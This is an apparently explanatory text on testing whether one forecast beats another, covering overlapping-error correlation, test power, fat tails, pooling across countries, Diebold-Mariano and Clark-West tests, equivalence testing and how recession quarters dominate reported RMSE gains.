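Forecasting several periods ahead creates serial correlation in the errors even if the forecasts are as good as possible. Suppose a forecaster predicts the price level twelve months ahead, and does this every month. Each error adds up twelve months of surprises, and two successive errors share eleven of those months. Twenty-four such forecasts cover only about two separate years. If the monthly surprises are independent and equally variable, the 24 squared errors contain about as much information as three independent ones. With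 an error correlation of 0.9, treating all 24 as independent would put the threshold for RMSE reduction at 14%, when it should be above 40%.

Statistical tests can adjust for overlap, but the adjustment needs an estimate of the serial correlation, and a short test period gives a poor one. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, simulated pairs of models that were equally accurate on average and compared them on 20 forecasts made eight periods ahead. The tests should have wrongly found a difference 10% of the time, but with three common ways of estimating the variance, they did so 22%, 27% and 32% of the time. With 80 forecasts, all three rates were about 14%.

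### The chance of detecting a real gain

A significance threshold limits the chance of mistaking luck for skill. A test's power is a separate quantity, the chance that it will detect a real improvement. With 80 forecasts and an error correlation of 0.9, the threshold is an RMSE reduction of 8%. A model whose true reduction is 8% will reach it in only about half of such tests, because its measured reduction is as likely to fall below 8% as above it.

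To detect the gain more reliably, the forecaster needs a longer test. For a one-sided test at the 5% level that succeeds four times in five, the approximation gives

T ≈ (1 − ρ²) × (2.49 ÷ log of the RMSE ratio)²,

where 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power.

| True RMSE reduction | Forecasts needed, ρ = 0.5 | Forecasts needed, ρ = 0.9 | Forecasts needed, ρ = RMSE ratio |
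|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,760 | 450 | 230 |
| 10% | 420 | 106 | 106 |
| 20% | 93 | 24 | 45 |
| 30% | 36 | 9 | 25 |

The last column covers a common ideal case, in which the model makes the best use of everything in the benchmark forecast. Its error is then uncorrelated with the difference between the two forecasts, and the correlation between the two forecasts' errors equals the RMSE ratio. If the true reduction is 10%, for example, the correlation is 0.9. Small gains are easier to detect in this case than they would be with a fixed correlation, because a model that improves only slightly on its benchmark also makes nearly the same errors.

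Collecting 106 one-quarter-ahead forecasts takes more than 26 years, and collecting 420 takes 105 years. Monthly forecasts would shorten these periods to about 9 and 35 years, if the errors have no serial correlation.

A two-year test has little power to detect such a gain. If the true RMSE reduction is 10% and the error correlation is 0.9, the chance of a significant result is about 13% with eight quarterly forecasts and about 29% with 24 monthly forecasts. To be significant in the eight-quarter test, the measured reduction must be at least 27%, which is more than two and a half times the true gain. If journals or managers notice only significant results, the gains they see from short tests will be too large even if every forecaster is honest.

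Climate scientists have the same difficulty, because a seasonal forecast produces one outcome a year. In *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017) compared two versions of a summer temperature forecast over 17 years. One version started from realistic soil and snow conditions. They measured skill by the correlation between forecasts and outcomes instead of by RMSE. In central Europe, the realistic start raised this correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. If those were the true values, a 17-year test would detect the improvement only half the time. In three of the four regions, a test would need more than 40 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the usual standard in medical research. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, they estimated that detecting a rise in correlation from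 0.1 to 0.4 would take 120 winters.

The same study shows how much precision a researcher loses by treating two similar forecasts as independent. In western Africa, skill rose only from 0.69 to 0.75, but the correlation between the two forecasts was 0.98. A test that did not account for this correlation gave a p-value of 0.37, and one that did gave 0.026. In simulations based on these figures, the first test never detected the improvement, and the second detected it 54% of the time. The gain was still small, and Siegert and colleagues warn against confusing statistical with practical significance.

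A forecaster who can't wait for new data can lengthen the test by reserving more of the existing data. If the only aim is to maximise power, Clark and McCracken suggest a test sample at least as long as the initial estimation sample, and perhaps much longer. With 40 years of quarterly data, that would mean at least 80 test forecasts. However, the early forecasts would come from a model estimated on less data than the forecaster has today. If the model has many coefficients, the test may understate how well the model would forecast now.

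### Fat tails and rare events

The formulas so far assume normal errors. When large errors are more common, a few periods contribute much of each MSE and the ratio becomes less stable. Ashley repeated his simulations with errors built from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Squared errors from this distribution have four times the variance of squared normal errors with the same MSE. With uncorrelated errors, the critical ratio for 80 forecasts rose from 1.45 to 1.81, which is higher than the ratio for 40 forecasts with normal errors.

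At an error correlation of 0.9 the figure barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.19, and Ashley concluded that correlation matters much more than the shape of the tails. This result is partly due to his design, which draws the shared and unshared parts of the errors independently, so the two forecasts still differ by an ordinary amount in a period with a huge shared shock. Real forecasts may diverge most when the shock is largest, as they can in a crisis, and high correlation would then do less to limit the effect of heavy tails.

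With still fatter tails, the standard error no longer exists. The tail index measures how quickly extreme values become rare, and a variable with an index below 2 has infinite variance. Squaring a variable halves its index, as Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) point out in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*. Forecast errors with an index of 3 have finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and so have infinite variance. The difference between two forecasts' squared errors can then have infinite variance too. In simulations where it did and the forecasts were equally accurate, a nominal 5% test rejected equal accuracy as often as 70% of the time, and larger samples did not help.

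Frederiksen and colleagues show that allowing for fat tails can change a practical conclusion. For forecasts of the risk in emerging-market currencies, the standard test favoured a GARCH-type model, which tracks changing volatility, over each of nine competitors. A method that allows for fat tails could not reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts from recent data were just as good. Fat tails are plausible for exchange rates and asset returns, so this is mainly a concern in finance.

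Forecasts of rare events are also hard to compare because few days in a test provide new evidence. Banks forecast value-at-risk, a loss that should be exceeded on only a small share of days, such as 2.5%. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that when the loss stays within both of two competing limits, the difference between their scores depends only on the limits, which were known in advance. Only days when the loss exceeds at least one limit provide new evidence, so the number of those days is the effective sample size. For a well-calibrated 2.5% limit, a 250-day test contains about six. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025), a simulation study, finds that tests of extreme risk forecasts need several years of daily data to be reliable.

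### Many series instead of many years

If a two-year test is too short for one country, a researcher can test the model on many. Eight quarters for each of 29 countries provide 232 forecasts. The more the countries share the same surprises, the less evidence the other countries' forecasts add to the eight from one country.

Suppose that the loss differentials of any two countries in the same quarter have a correlation of c. For estimating the average gain, n countries are then equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/c. At a correlation of 0.3, 29 countries are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, and 127 countries to 3.3. The 232 forecasts would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones, a useful increase on eight, but nearly a hundred more countries would add almost nothing.

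When the model beats the benchmark in every country at once, the results from each country provide much of the same evidence. This correlation between countries makes a gain harder to establish, whereas correlation between the two methods' errors makes it easier, because the shared part of the errors cancels in the comparison.

*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) develops a formal test of whether two sets of forecasts are equally accurate across many countries. It divides the difference between the two forecasts' losses in each country into an average gain, the effect of shocks common to all countries, and a local remainder. Averaging over more countries shrinks the local remainder towards zero but doesn't remove the effect of the common shocks. The paper compares the growth forecasts of the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for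 29 countries over 1998–2016, and the IMF's inflation forecasts with a random walk for 127 countries over 1991–2019. Both comparisons showed strong dependence between countries. The OECD and IMF forecasts differed little in accuracy, while the difference between the IMF and the random walk was significant, especially before the financial crisis. Pooling countries can therefore establish a difference despite common shocks, although the inflation comparison also had 29 years of data.

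Nearby points on a map also don't provide independent evidence, because their temperatures vary together. Siegert and colleagues tested their two temperature forecasts at 6,964 land points and found a significant improvement at 443 of them, or 6.4%. If the two forecasts were equally good everywhere, about 5% of points would appear significant by chance. If the points were also independent, the probability of finding 443 or more would be about two in ten million. But Siegert and colleagues estimated that the map contained only about 90 independent regions, and with so few, 6.4% is well within the range of chance. The count of significant points therefore adds no evidence of a general improvement, though it doesn't contradict the gains they found in particular regions.

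A researcher can also pool forecasts across series, forecast dates and horizons at once. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) simulates forecasts of the costs of many technologies, from every possible starting year to every later year in the data. These forecasts are numerous, but they overlap heavily and their errors are substantially correlated. The study therefore repeats the procedure on many artificial data sets to find how much its results would vary by chance. This avoids guessing an effective sample size, but it requires a realistic model of how the data arise.

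Pooling also changes what the researcher estimates. An average over countries can show a gain even if the model makes forecasts worse in some of them, or no gain because improvements in some countries cancel out losses in others. Akgun and colleagues therefore test groups of countries as well as the overall average, and Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, develop tests for groups of countries and for separate periods. If all the forecasts come from the same two years, even a precise average describes only conditions in those years. If inflation was falling everywhere at the time, for example, a model that did well in 100 countries has been tested in only one episode of falling inflation.

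## Tests of equal forecast accuracy and what each one tests

The significance thresholds above assume normal errors and a known error correlation. A researcher who has both sets of forecasts can drop these assumptions and test the loss differential directly, which is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's in each period. The most widely used test of this kind is the one Diebold and Mariano proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). Its p-value depends on how the researcher estimates the differential's variability, and its interpretation on how they define "equally accurate".

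### The Diebold-Mariano test

The null hypothesis is that the loss differential averages zero in the long run. In the earlier example of eight quarterly growth forecasts, the mean differential is 0.02, in favour of the model.

The next step is to estimate the long-run variance, which is the variance of the differentials plus twice their autocovariances. An autocovariance is the average product of two deviations from the mean a fixed number of periods apart. Even good forecasts made h periods ahead have errors that overlap for h − 1 periods, so Diebold and Mariano include h − 1 autocovariances to allow for serial correlation. One-quarter-ahead forecasts need none, so the long-run variance is the ordinary variance, 0.001875.

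The test statistic is the mean differential divided by its standard error:

DM = mean differential ÷ √(long-run variance ÷ T),

where T is the number of forecasts. In the example, this is 0.02 ÷ 0.0153 = 1.31. In large samples the statistic is approximately standard normal if the null hypothesis is true, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.19.

The errors don't have to be normal, and the two sets of errors can be correlated, because the differentials already reflect any shared part. Researchers can also use a measure of loss other than squared error. The main requirement is that the differential's mean and variance stay stable over the test window.

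### Corrections for small samples

With only eight forecasts, the normal approximation makes differences look more significant than they are. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two changes in 1997. They multiply the statistic by

√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) ÷ T)

and compare the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal. In the example the multiplier is 0.935, the corrected statistic is 1.22 and the p-value is about 0.26. For one-step forecasts, this is the same as an ordinary t-test of whether the differentials average zero. With absolute errors in place of squared ones, the corrected statistic falls to 0.80 and the p-value rises to 0.45.

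The correction matters more at longer horizons. Suppose the same eight differentials came from forecasts made two quarters ahead. The first autocovariance is negative, at about −0.0006, so including it reduces the long-run variance from 0.0019 to 0.0007. The uncorrected statistic rises to 2.14, above the usual normal critical value of 1.96, but the correction lowers it to 1.73, with a p-value of about 0.13. If the forecasts were made three quarters ahead, the estimated long-run variance would be −0.0011. A variance can't be negative, so the statistic couldn't be calculated. Eight observations are too few to estimate even two autocovariances reliably.

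Researchers can avoid negative variance estimates by giving distant autocovariances less weight, as the common Newey-West method does. But the estimate is still noisy, and standard critical values don't account for that noise. This is one reason for the excess rejections described earlier in Clark and McCracken's simulations of 20 forecasts made eight periods ahead.

Coroneo and Iacone, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in Small Samples Using Fixed-Smoothing Asymptotics* (2020), use critical values that allow for the noise in the variance estimate. The usual theory assumes that the number of autocovariances used in the estimate becomes a negligible share of the sample as the sample grows. Fixed-smoothing theory keeps that share constant, so its critical values account for the noise. In their simulations, the tests rejected a true null hypothesis about as often as they should, even in small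 samples.

One version they recommend sets the bandwidth, which determines how many autocovariances count, to the square root of the sample size, rounded down. For eight quarters the bandwidth is two, which gives the first autocovariance half its full weight. The statistic rises to 1.58, but the 5% critical value is 2.72 instead of 1.96. Under these methods, the example is therefore significant only when the researcher treats the forecasts as two-step and omits the correction.

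### Two meanings of equal accuracy

A model with estimated coefficients can forecast badly because its predictors are useless or because its estimates are imprecise. Researchers use two null hypotheses, depending on whether they want to count imprecise estimates against the model.

Suppose quarterly growth varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and no serial correlation. The benchmark always forecasts zero, and the model forecasts the average of 40 earlier quarters. The two models are nested, because fixing the model's one coefficient at zero turns it into the benchmark.

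The first null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate as made in practice, with estimated coefficients. Giacomini and White developed this approach in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006). The benchmark's expected MSE is 1 + μ², because it misses the mean by μ. The model's expected MSE is 1 + 1/40, or 1.025, because the average of 40 quarters has a sampling variance of 1/40. The two are equal when μ is about 0.16.

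The second null hypothesis, which Clark and McCracken call population-level predictive ability, is that the forecasts would be equally accurate if the forecasters knew the true coefficients. West developed the theory for this hypothesis in 1996. If the forecaster knew μ, the model's MSE would be 1, so the forecasts would be equally accurate only if μ were zero.

| True mean μ | Benchmark's expected MSE | Model's expected MSE | Change in RMSE from using the model | True under which null |
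|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.025 | +1.2% | Equal at true coefficients |
| 0.10 | 1.010 | 1.025 | +0.7% | Neither |
| 0.16 | 1.025 | 1.025 | 0 | Equal as made |
| 0.25 | 1.063 | 1.025 | −1.8% | Neither |

In the second row, growth has a non-zero mean, so a test of equality at the true coefficients should reject in the model's favour, given enough data. But with 40 quarters of data, the model's expected errors are larger than those from always forecasting zero. Clark and McCracken use the phrase "raising the bar" for the hypothesis about forecasts as made, because the extra coefficients have to be non-zero and also estimated well enough that including them makes the forecasts more accurate.

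A central bank choosing between two forecasts for next quarter needs to know how accurate the forecasts themselves are. An economist studying whether unemployment contains any information about future inflation may care more about the true coefficients. Diebold wrote in 2015 that he and Mariano had intended their test for comparing forecasts, not models, so it is closer to what the central bank needs.

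### Why nested models need different treatment

Estimating coefficients usually adds uncertainty to a comparison. West's formula for the variance of the average loss therefore has three parts: the variance if the coefficients were known, the variance from estimating them, and a term for the covariance between the two. The weight on the second part depends on the estimation scheme and on the length of the test relative to the estimation sample. When the test and estimation samples are equally long, the weight is 1 under fixed estimation, 0.67 under rolling estimation and 0.61 under expanding estimation. For an eight-quarter test after 60 quarters of estimation, it is between 0.12 and 0.14 under all three schemes, so estimation contributes much less.

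The two extra parts disappear when the researcher estimates the coefficients by least squares and compares the forecasts by squared error. The true coefficients minimise expected squared error, so its slope is zero there, and small estimation errors have almost no effect on it. The ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic is then valid in large samples for two non-nested models. This doesn't hold in general if the researcher still estimates by least squares but compares absolute errors.

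Nested models are an exception. If the larger model's extra coefficients are zero, the two models make identical forecasts at the true coefficients, so the loss differential is zero in every period. Its variance is therefore also zero, which violates an assumption of West's theory. The actual differential reflects only the small effect of estimation error, which on average makes the larger model less accurate. In the first row of the table, this effect raises the model's expected MSE 0.025 above the benchmark's. With ten unnecessary coefficients and 100 observations, the increase in MSE would be roughly 10% or a little more.

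The Diebold-Mariano statistic therefore tends to be negative when the extra coefficients are useless, so a test that uses normal critical values rejects equal accuracy too rarely. In the example with μ = 0, 40 quarters of fixed estimation and 40 test quarters, a one-sided 5% test would favour the model only about 2.4% of the time. Extending the test period to 160 quarters would lower this to 1.5%. The correct critical values depend on the number of extra coefficients and the relative sizes of the estimation and test samples, so researchers need special tables or simulations.

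### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West offered a simpler solution in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (2007). They add the squared difference between the two forecasts to each loss differential:

adjusted differential = benchmark error² − model error² + (benchmark forecast − model forecast)².

When the extra coefficients are zero, the forecasts differ only because the larger model's estimates of those coefficients are imprecise. The average squared difference between the forecasts then estimates how much this imprecision adds to the larger model's MSE. In the first row of the table it averages 0.025, which cancels the larger model's expected disadvantage. The researcher then uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the adjusted differentials average more than zero. Clark and West found that normal critical values work well, though the test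 then rejects a true null hypothesis slightly too rarely.

Some algebra shows what the adjustment measures. The difference between the two forecasts equals the difference between their errors, so

adjusted differential = 2 × benchmark error × (benchmark error − model error).

The adjusted differential is twice the quantity that Clark and McCracken list for a forecast encompassing test, which checks whether the benchmark already contains everything useful in the model's forecast. Its average is the rate at which MSE starts to fall when a forecaster shifts weight from the benchmark to the model. A positive average means that giving the model a little weight would have reduced the MSE. The unadjusted differential has a positive average only if the best weight on the model is more than one half.

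A model can therefore pass the Clark-West test with a higher RMSE than the benchmark. In the eight-quarter example, the benchmark errors are 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. A larger model that moves every forecast in the right direction but too far might have errors of −0.3, 0.3, −0.4, 0.3, −0.3, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2. Its RMSE is 9% higher than the benchmark's, but every adjusted differential is positive and the Clark-West statistic is 4.8, well above the one-sided 5% critical value of 1.645. The larger model contains valuable information, since averaging the two forecasts would have reduced every error to at most 0.05, but replacing the benchmark with it would have made the forecasts worse.

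The original model in the example had a lower RMSE than the benchmark. If the two models were nested, the adjustment would raise the average differential from 0.020 to 0.0275 and the statistic from 1.22 to 1.63. The one-sided p-value would fall from 0.13 to about 0.07. The two p-values are for different hypotheses, so the lower one isn't stronger evidence of a reduction in RMSE. A paper that reports a Clark-West result should also report the RMSEs, because the result can be significant even when the model's RMSE wasn't lower.

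### Objections to testing forecasts as made

Giacomini and White avoid the problem with nested models by limiting the length of the estimation sample. Estimation error then never shrinks to zero, so the forecasts remain different and the loss differential keeps a positive variance. Researchers can therefore use the ordinary statistic and normal critical values for nested models.

In *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020), McCracken gave a counterexample under fixed estimation in which the null hypothesis is true but the test statistic grows without limit as the test period gets longer.

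The growth example with μ = 0.16 shows how this can happen. The model and the benchmark are equally accurate on average over all possible 40-quarter samples, but the forecaster draws only one. The model's MSE from then on will be about 1.003 if that sample's average is 0.10 and about 1.059 if it is 0.40, compared with 1.025 for the benchmark. A long enough test will detect the resulting difference in accuracy. At a nominal 5% level, the test would reject about 6% of the time with eight forecasts, 11% with 40 and 27% with 160.

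These rejections are false only as statements about the average over possible estimation samples, and are correct about the model with its particular estimates, which is what matters to someone who intends to keep using those estimates. Rolling estimation removes the problem in a long test, because the sample keeps changing and lucky and unlucky estimates average out. In a two-year test, rolling estimation differs little from fixed estimation, because the last forecast would still use 33 of the 40 quarters used for the first. But the distortion is small in such a short test anyway.

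A separate dispute concerns the conditional version of Giacomini and White's test. Its null hypothesis is that nothing known on the forecast date, such as the latest loss differential, helps predict which forecast will do better. Zhu and Timmermann argued in 2020 that this hypothesis can't be true under rolling estimation. McCracken replied in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2020) with an example in which it is true, but concluded that such cases are unlikely and that the test usually has low power. The dispute doesn't affect tests of average accuracy under rolling estimation.

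### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they may also be compatible with a large difference. In the eight-quarter example, a 95% confidence interval for the mean loss differential runs from −0.019 to 0.059. These endpoints correspond to an MSE 22% higher and 69% lower than the benchmark's MSE of 0.085.

A researcher who wants evidence that two forecasts are equally accurate needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, ideally before seeing the results, within which a difference in accuracy would be too small to matter. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that the model is worse by more than the margin and that it is better by more than the margin, and concludes that the forecasts are equivalent only after rejecting both. At the 5% level, this means checking that a 90% confidence interval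 for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, provide data for such a check. They forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from its latest value, economic data and technical indicators. Their models included linear regression and two kinds of neural network designed for sequences, a plain recurrent network (RNN) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM). They trained the models on data from January 2006 to about September 2021 and tested them on the 966 trading days to July 2025. For the final tests, they averaged the forecasts of ten networks of each kind.

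| Forecast | RMSE, index points | Diebold-Mariano p-value against no change | 95% interval for the difference in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | | |
| LSTM average | 53.90 | 0.178 | −0.6% to +3.4% |
| RNN average | 53.71 | 0.250 | −0.7% to +2.8% |

Sitaula and Opitz warn that these results don't show that the networks match the no-change forecast, and say the test lacks the power to demonstrate any meaningful difference. The last column, calculated from their published test statistics, is more informative. The LSTM's entry is based on an average squared error 79.5 higher than the benchmark's, with a standard error of about 59. The test would probably miss a true RMSE difference much below 3%, but its results make a reduction of more than 0.7% unlikely for either kind of network.

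The networks can be treated as equivalent to the no-change forecast at a margin of 5%, but not at 2%, because the 90% intervals run from −0.3% to +3.1% for the LSTM and from −0.4% to +2.5% for the RNN. Even a 2% margin might be too generous for an investor. An RMSE reduction of 0.6% corresponds to an out-of-sample R² of about 1.3%, and Campbell and Thompson argued that very small R² values can be worth having. The results therefore rule out the large gains that some papers report, but not a small, profitable one.

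Such large gains can come from the evaluation itself. Sitaula and Opitz describe papers that smooth the prices used to score the forecasts, leave out the no-change benchmark and report only the best of several training runs. They estimate that these practices together could turn an RMSE of about 55 into one of about 34, which would look like a 36% reduction against the true no-change RMSE of 53.16. No significance test on the resulting figures would detect these practices.

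The Czech National Bank has run a much shorter comparison, but under live conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the average error for GDP growth in the current quarter was 0.22 percentage points for a machine-learning model and 0.21 for the bank's economists. The model, a Random Forest, averages 1,000 simple models, each using a random part of the data. It ran without human intervention, while the economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement. Both had the same data and made their forecasts on the same day. The bank's governor said that the model was already as good as the economists and would soon be better. An earlier comparison at the bank, *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, found a statistical model comparable to the bank's official predictions up to six quarters ahead.

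The comparison began in 2023, so it covered at most 15 quarters by the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes doesn't define "average error", but if it means RMSE, the Random Forest's was about 5% higher than the economists', although rounding alone allows anything from no difference to 10%. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.9, an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 16% lower to 31% higher. A correlation of 0.98 would narrow this to between 5% lower and 16% higher. Such a high correlation is plausible if the Random Forest was among the models the economists consulted.

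These results are therefore consistent with the governor's claim, but also with a sizeable advantage for the economists. If the two were equally accurate, the bank would need about 180 quarters (45 years) of forecasts to have an 80% chance of establishing that their RMSEs were within 10% of each other, assuming an error correlation of 0.9, or about 37 quarters (just over nine years) with a correlation of 0.98.

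Even if the two forecasts were equally accurate, averaging them could still reduce the error. If two unbiased forecasts have the same RMSE and an error correlation of 0.9, their average has an RMSE about 2.5% lower than either. At a correlation of 0.98, the gain is only 0.5%, so the bank would lose little by using only the forecast that was cheaper to produce.

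## How crisis quarters and calm years change the reported gain

The Czech National Bank's comparison began in 2023, so neither the model nor the economists had to forecast the pandemic. If it had begun in 2020, two or three quarters could have decided the outcome. An RMSE reduction gives most weight to the periods when the benchmark made its largest errors, so even a test that covers decades can depend on a few forecasts. Calm periods can produce extreme percentages for single years, because the benchmark makes almost no error in them.

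### How sub-periods combine

Suppose a researcher splits the test window into sub-periods, such as recessions and expansions. The MSE ratio for the whole window is

MSE ratio = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where r is the model's MSE divided by the benchmark's MSE in a sub-period, and w is that sub-period's share of the benchmark's total squared error. The shares add up to one. This is the rule described earlier for pooling several horizons, applied to time. It holds exactly, because each product is the model's squared error in one sub-period divided by the benchmark's squared error in the whole window.

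In the eight-quarter example, the first year accounts for 56% of the benchmark's squared error and has an MSE ratio of 0.68. The second year accounts for the other 44% and has a ratio of 0.87. Weighted by these shares, the average ratio is 0.765, which gives the RMSE reduction of 12.6%.

A short sub-period can have a large weight in the overall RMSE. If one quarter in ten is a recession quarter, and the benchmark's RMSE is four times as large in recessions as in expansions, recessions account for 64% of its mean squared error. A model that halves the RMSE in recessions would then reduce the overall RMSE by 28%, even if it gave no benefit in the other nine quarters out of ten.

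The same identity gives the influence of a single quarter. If a quarter has weight w and ratio r, leaving it out changes the whole-window MSE ratio from R to (R − wr) ÷ (1 − w). A quarter is influential only if its weight is large and its ratio differs from that of the other quarters. The year 1983 in Inoue and Kilian's inflation test, mentioned earlier, is an example.

### One very large miss

Now add a ninth quarter to the example, in which growth collapses. The benchmark misses by 10 percentage points and the model by 8.

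| Test | Ninth quarter's share of benchmark squared error | RMSE reduction | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight quarters | | 12.6% | 1.22 |
| Ninth quarter: benchmark misses by 10, model by 8 | 99.3% | 19.9% | 1.00 |
| Ninth quarter: benchmark misses by 8, model by 10 | 98.9% | −24.7% | −1.00 |

The RMSE reduction is 20% in the ninth quarter alone and almost exactly the same over all nine quarters. If the model's and the benchmark's errors in the ninth quarter were swapped, the model would look 24.7% worse than the benchmark over the nine quarters. The eight earlier quarters hardly affect either result.

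The last column gives the corrected Diebold-Mariano t-statistic. When one differential, D, is far larger than the others, the mean of n differentials is about D/n. Their standard deviation is about D/√n, so the standard error of the mean is also about D/n. The t-statistic is the mean divided by its standard error, so it approaches 1, or −1 if the model did worse in that quarter, however large D is and however many quarters the test covers. With nine quarters, a value of 1 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.35.

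A very large win in one quarter can raise the percentage while weakening the evidence. If a model had a t-statistic of 3 after 80 ordinary quarters, a large enough win in the next quarter would pull it down towards 1. If k quarters have equally large differentials, all in the model's favour, the statistic approaches roughly √k in a long test. It would take about four such quarters to reach the usual threshold of 2, and they would need to be independent. Four consecutive quarters of the same recession are not independent, and together they provide closer to one quarter's worth of evidence than four.

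### Recessions in tests of US forecasts

In their 2013 handbook chapter *Forecasting Output*, Chauvet and Potter forecast quarterly US GDP growth one and two quarters ahead for 1992–2010, using real-time data (the figures as they stood on each forecast date), and scored recessions and expansions separately. According to Siliverstovs (2019), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, the forecasts they compared included those from vector autoregressions, a structural model of the economy, a factor model that switches between phases of the business cycle, and a survey of professional forecasters. Errors were typically larger in recessions. In expansions, neither the elaborate models nor the professionals clearly beat an autoregression with two lags.

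Siliverstovs then re-examined a model by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, which predicts GDP growth from up to twelve monthly indicators, such as employment, retail sales and share prices. The test covered 107 quarters from 1985 to 2011, only 14 of them in recessions. It again used real-time data and a two-lag autoregression as the benchmark. For forecasts made in the first week after the quarter ended, the twelve-indicator version reduced RMSE by 22% overall, 58% in recessions and 3.5% in expansions.

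The 14 recession quarters made up 13% of the test period but accounted for 42% of the benchmark's squared error and about 90% of the model's total reduction in squared error. With forecasts made a month earlier, the overall reduction was still 19%, although the model was about 1% worse than the benchmark in expansions.

The model was about as accurate in recessions as in expansions, with an RMSE of 1.56 and 1.63 respectively, while the autoregression's RMSE was 3.72 in recessions and 1.69 in expansions. The percentage reduction in RMSE was large in recessions because the autoregression used only past GDP growth and so could not react to a downturn until it appeared in the GDP figures. The monthly indicators kept the model's accuracy from worsening in the same way, which is a real advantage but would seldom have helped in an ordinary year.

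Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, applied the same approach to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's nowcasting model. The bank has published its nowcasts since 2016 and has reconstructed earlier ones from the data available at the time. Each quarter from the start of 2002 to the second quarter of 2020 has 21 weekly nowcasts, the first made 20 weeks before the first official GDP estimate and the last in the same week as the estimate. The benchmark in the table below is the historical mean of GDP growth.

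| Nowcast and test period | Recession quarters | Recession share of benchmark squared error | RMSE reduction, all quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release week, 2002–2019 | 7 of 72 | 58% | 33% | 1% | 72% |
| Release week, 2002–mid-2020 | 9 of 74 | 91% | 44% | 1% | 50% |
| 20 weeks earlier, 2002–2019 | 7 of 72 | 58% | −8% | −31% | 12% |
| 20 weeks earlier, 2002–mid-2020 | 9 of 74 | 91% | 3% | −31% | 7% |

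In the 2007–2009 recession, the release-week nowcast had an MSE 92% below that of the historical mean, which is an RMSE reduction of 72%. In expansions its MSE was only 2% lower, and that result depends on which official GDP figure is used as the outcome. With the first estimate, the nowcast's MSE in expansions was 9% lower than the historical mean's, but with the third it was 4% higher.

The first two quarters of 2020 accounted for 78% of the historical mean's squared error over the 74 quarters. US output shrank at an annual rate of 31.7% in the second quarter. Twenty weeks before the official estimate, the New York model did not predict a severe recession. Both it and the historical mean missed by more than 30 percentage points, though the model's error was slightly smaller. According to Siliverstovs, this one quarter changed the model's result over the whole period from an 8% loss against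 the historical mean to a 3% gain.

The same quarter also affected the comparison between earlier and later nowcasts. Before 2020, the model's MSE fell almost steadily as more data arrived, from 5.6 at 20 weeks to 2.2 in the release week. With 2020 included, it rose from 3.7 seven weeks before the release to 6.8 in the release week, so the additional data appeared to make the model worse. The nowcasts for the second quarter of 2020 happened to be close to the outcome in the middle of the sequence and then became too optimistic.

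A pattern found in GDP might not hold for other series. In *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters* (2020), Siliverstovs and Wochner tested 216 US economic series, from house building to interest rates, over 1985–2018. Their benchmark was an autoregression with four lags. Their model added five factors that summarise the common movements of about a hundred series. For longer horizons, they counted a few quarters after each recession as part of it, because growth over the past year stays low for some time after a recession ends.

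| Horizon | Series with lower RMSE, whole window | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 50% | 39% | 62% |
| Two quarters | 46% | 25% | 63% |
| Four quarters | 48% | 25% | 69% |

For at least two thirds of the series at each horizon, the factor model did better relative to the benchmark over the whole window than in expansions alone. GDP growth over four quarters is an extreme case. The factor model's RMSE was 9% lower than the benchmark's over the whole window, 24% lower in recessions and 23% higher in expansions. These percentages imply that the extended recessions accounted for about 73% of the benchmark's squared error, although they covered less than a fifth of the quarters.

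Recessions can also make a model look worse over the whole window than it was in expansions. One quarter ahead, the factor model's forecasts of consumer prices were as accurate as the benchmark's in expansions, but their RMSE was 34% higher in recessions. Over the whole window it was 11% higher, which is not representative of either phase. Siliverstovs and Wochner found differences between recessions and expansions even after replacing the most extreme values in their data, less than 0.25% of the total.

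### Plotting the running total

A researcher can see which quarters produced a gain by adding up the loss differentials in date order and plotting the running total. The change in the total between any two dates is the gain or loss over the quarters between them. Welch and Goyal introduced this plot in 2008 for forecasts of stock returns. In the eight-quarter example, the running totals are 0.05, 0.05, 0.12, 0.12, 0.07, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.16. Dividing the final total by the benchmark's total squared error, 0.68, gives the MSE reduction of 23.5%.

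If the model is slightly better in most periods, the line rises steadily. A flat line means neither method has a lasting advantage, and a sudden jump means one or two forecasts account for most of the difference between the methods. A line that rises for years and then falls indicates the model has lost its advantage. A single average would hide this change. Some researchers subtract the errors the other way round, as Siliverstovs does for the New York nowcasts, so a falling line favours the model.

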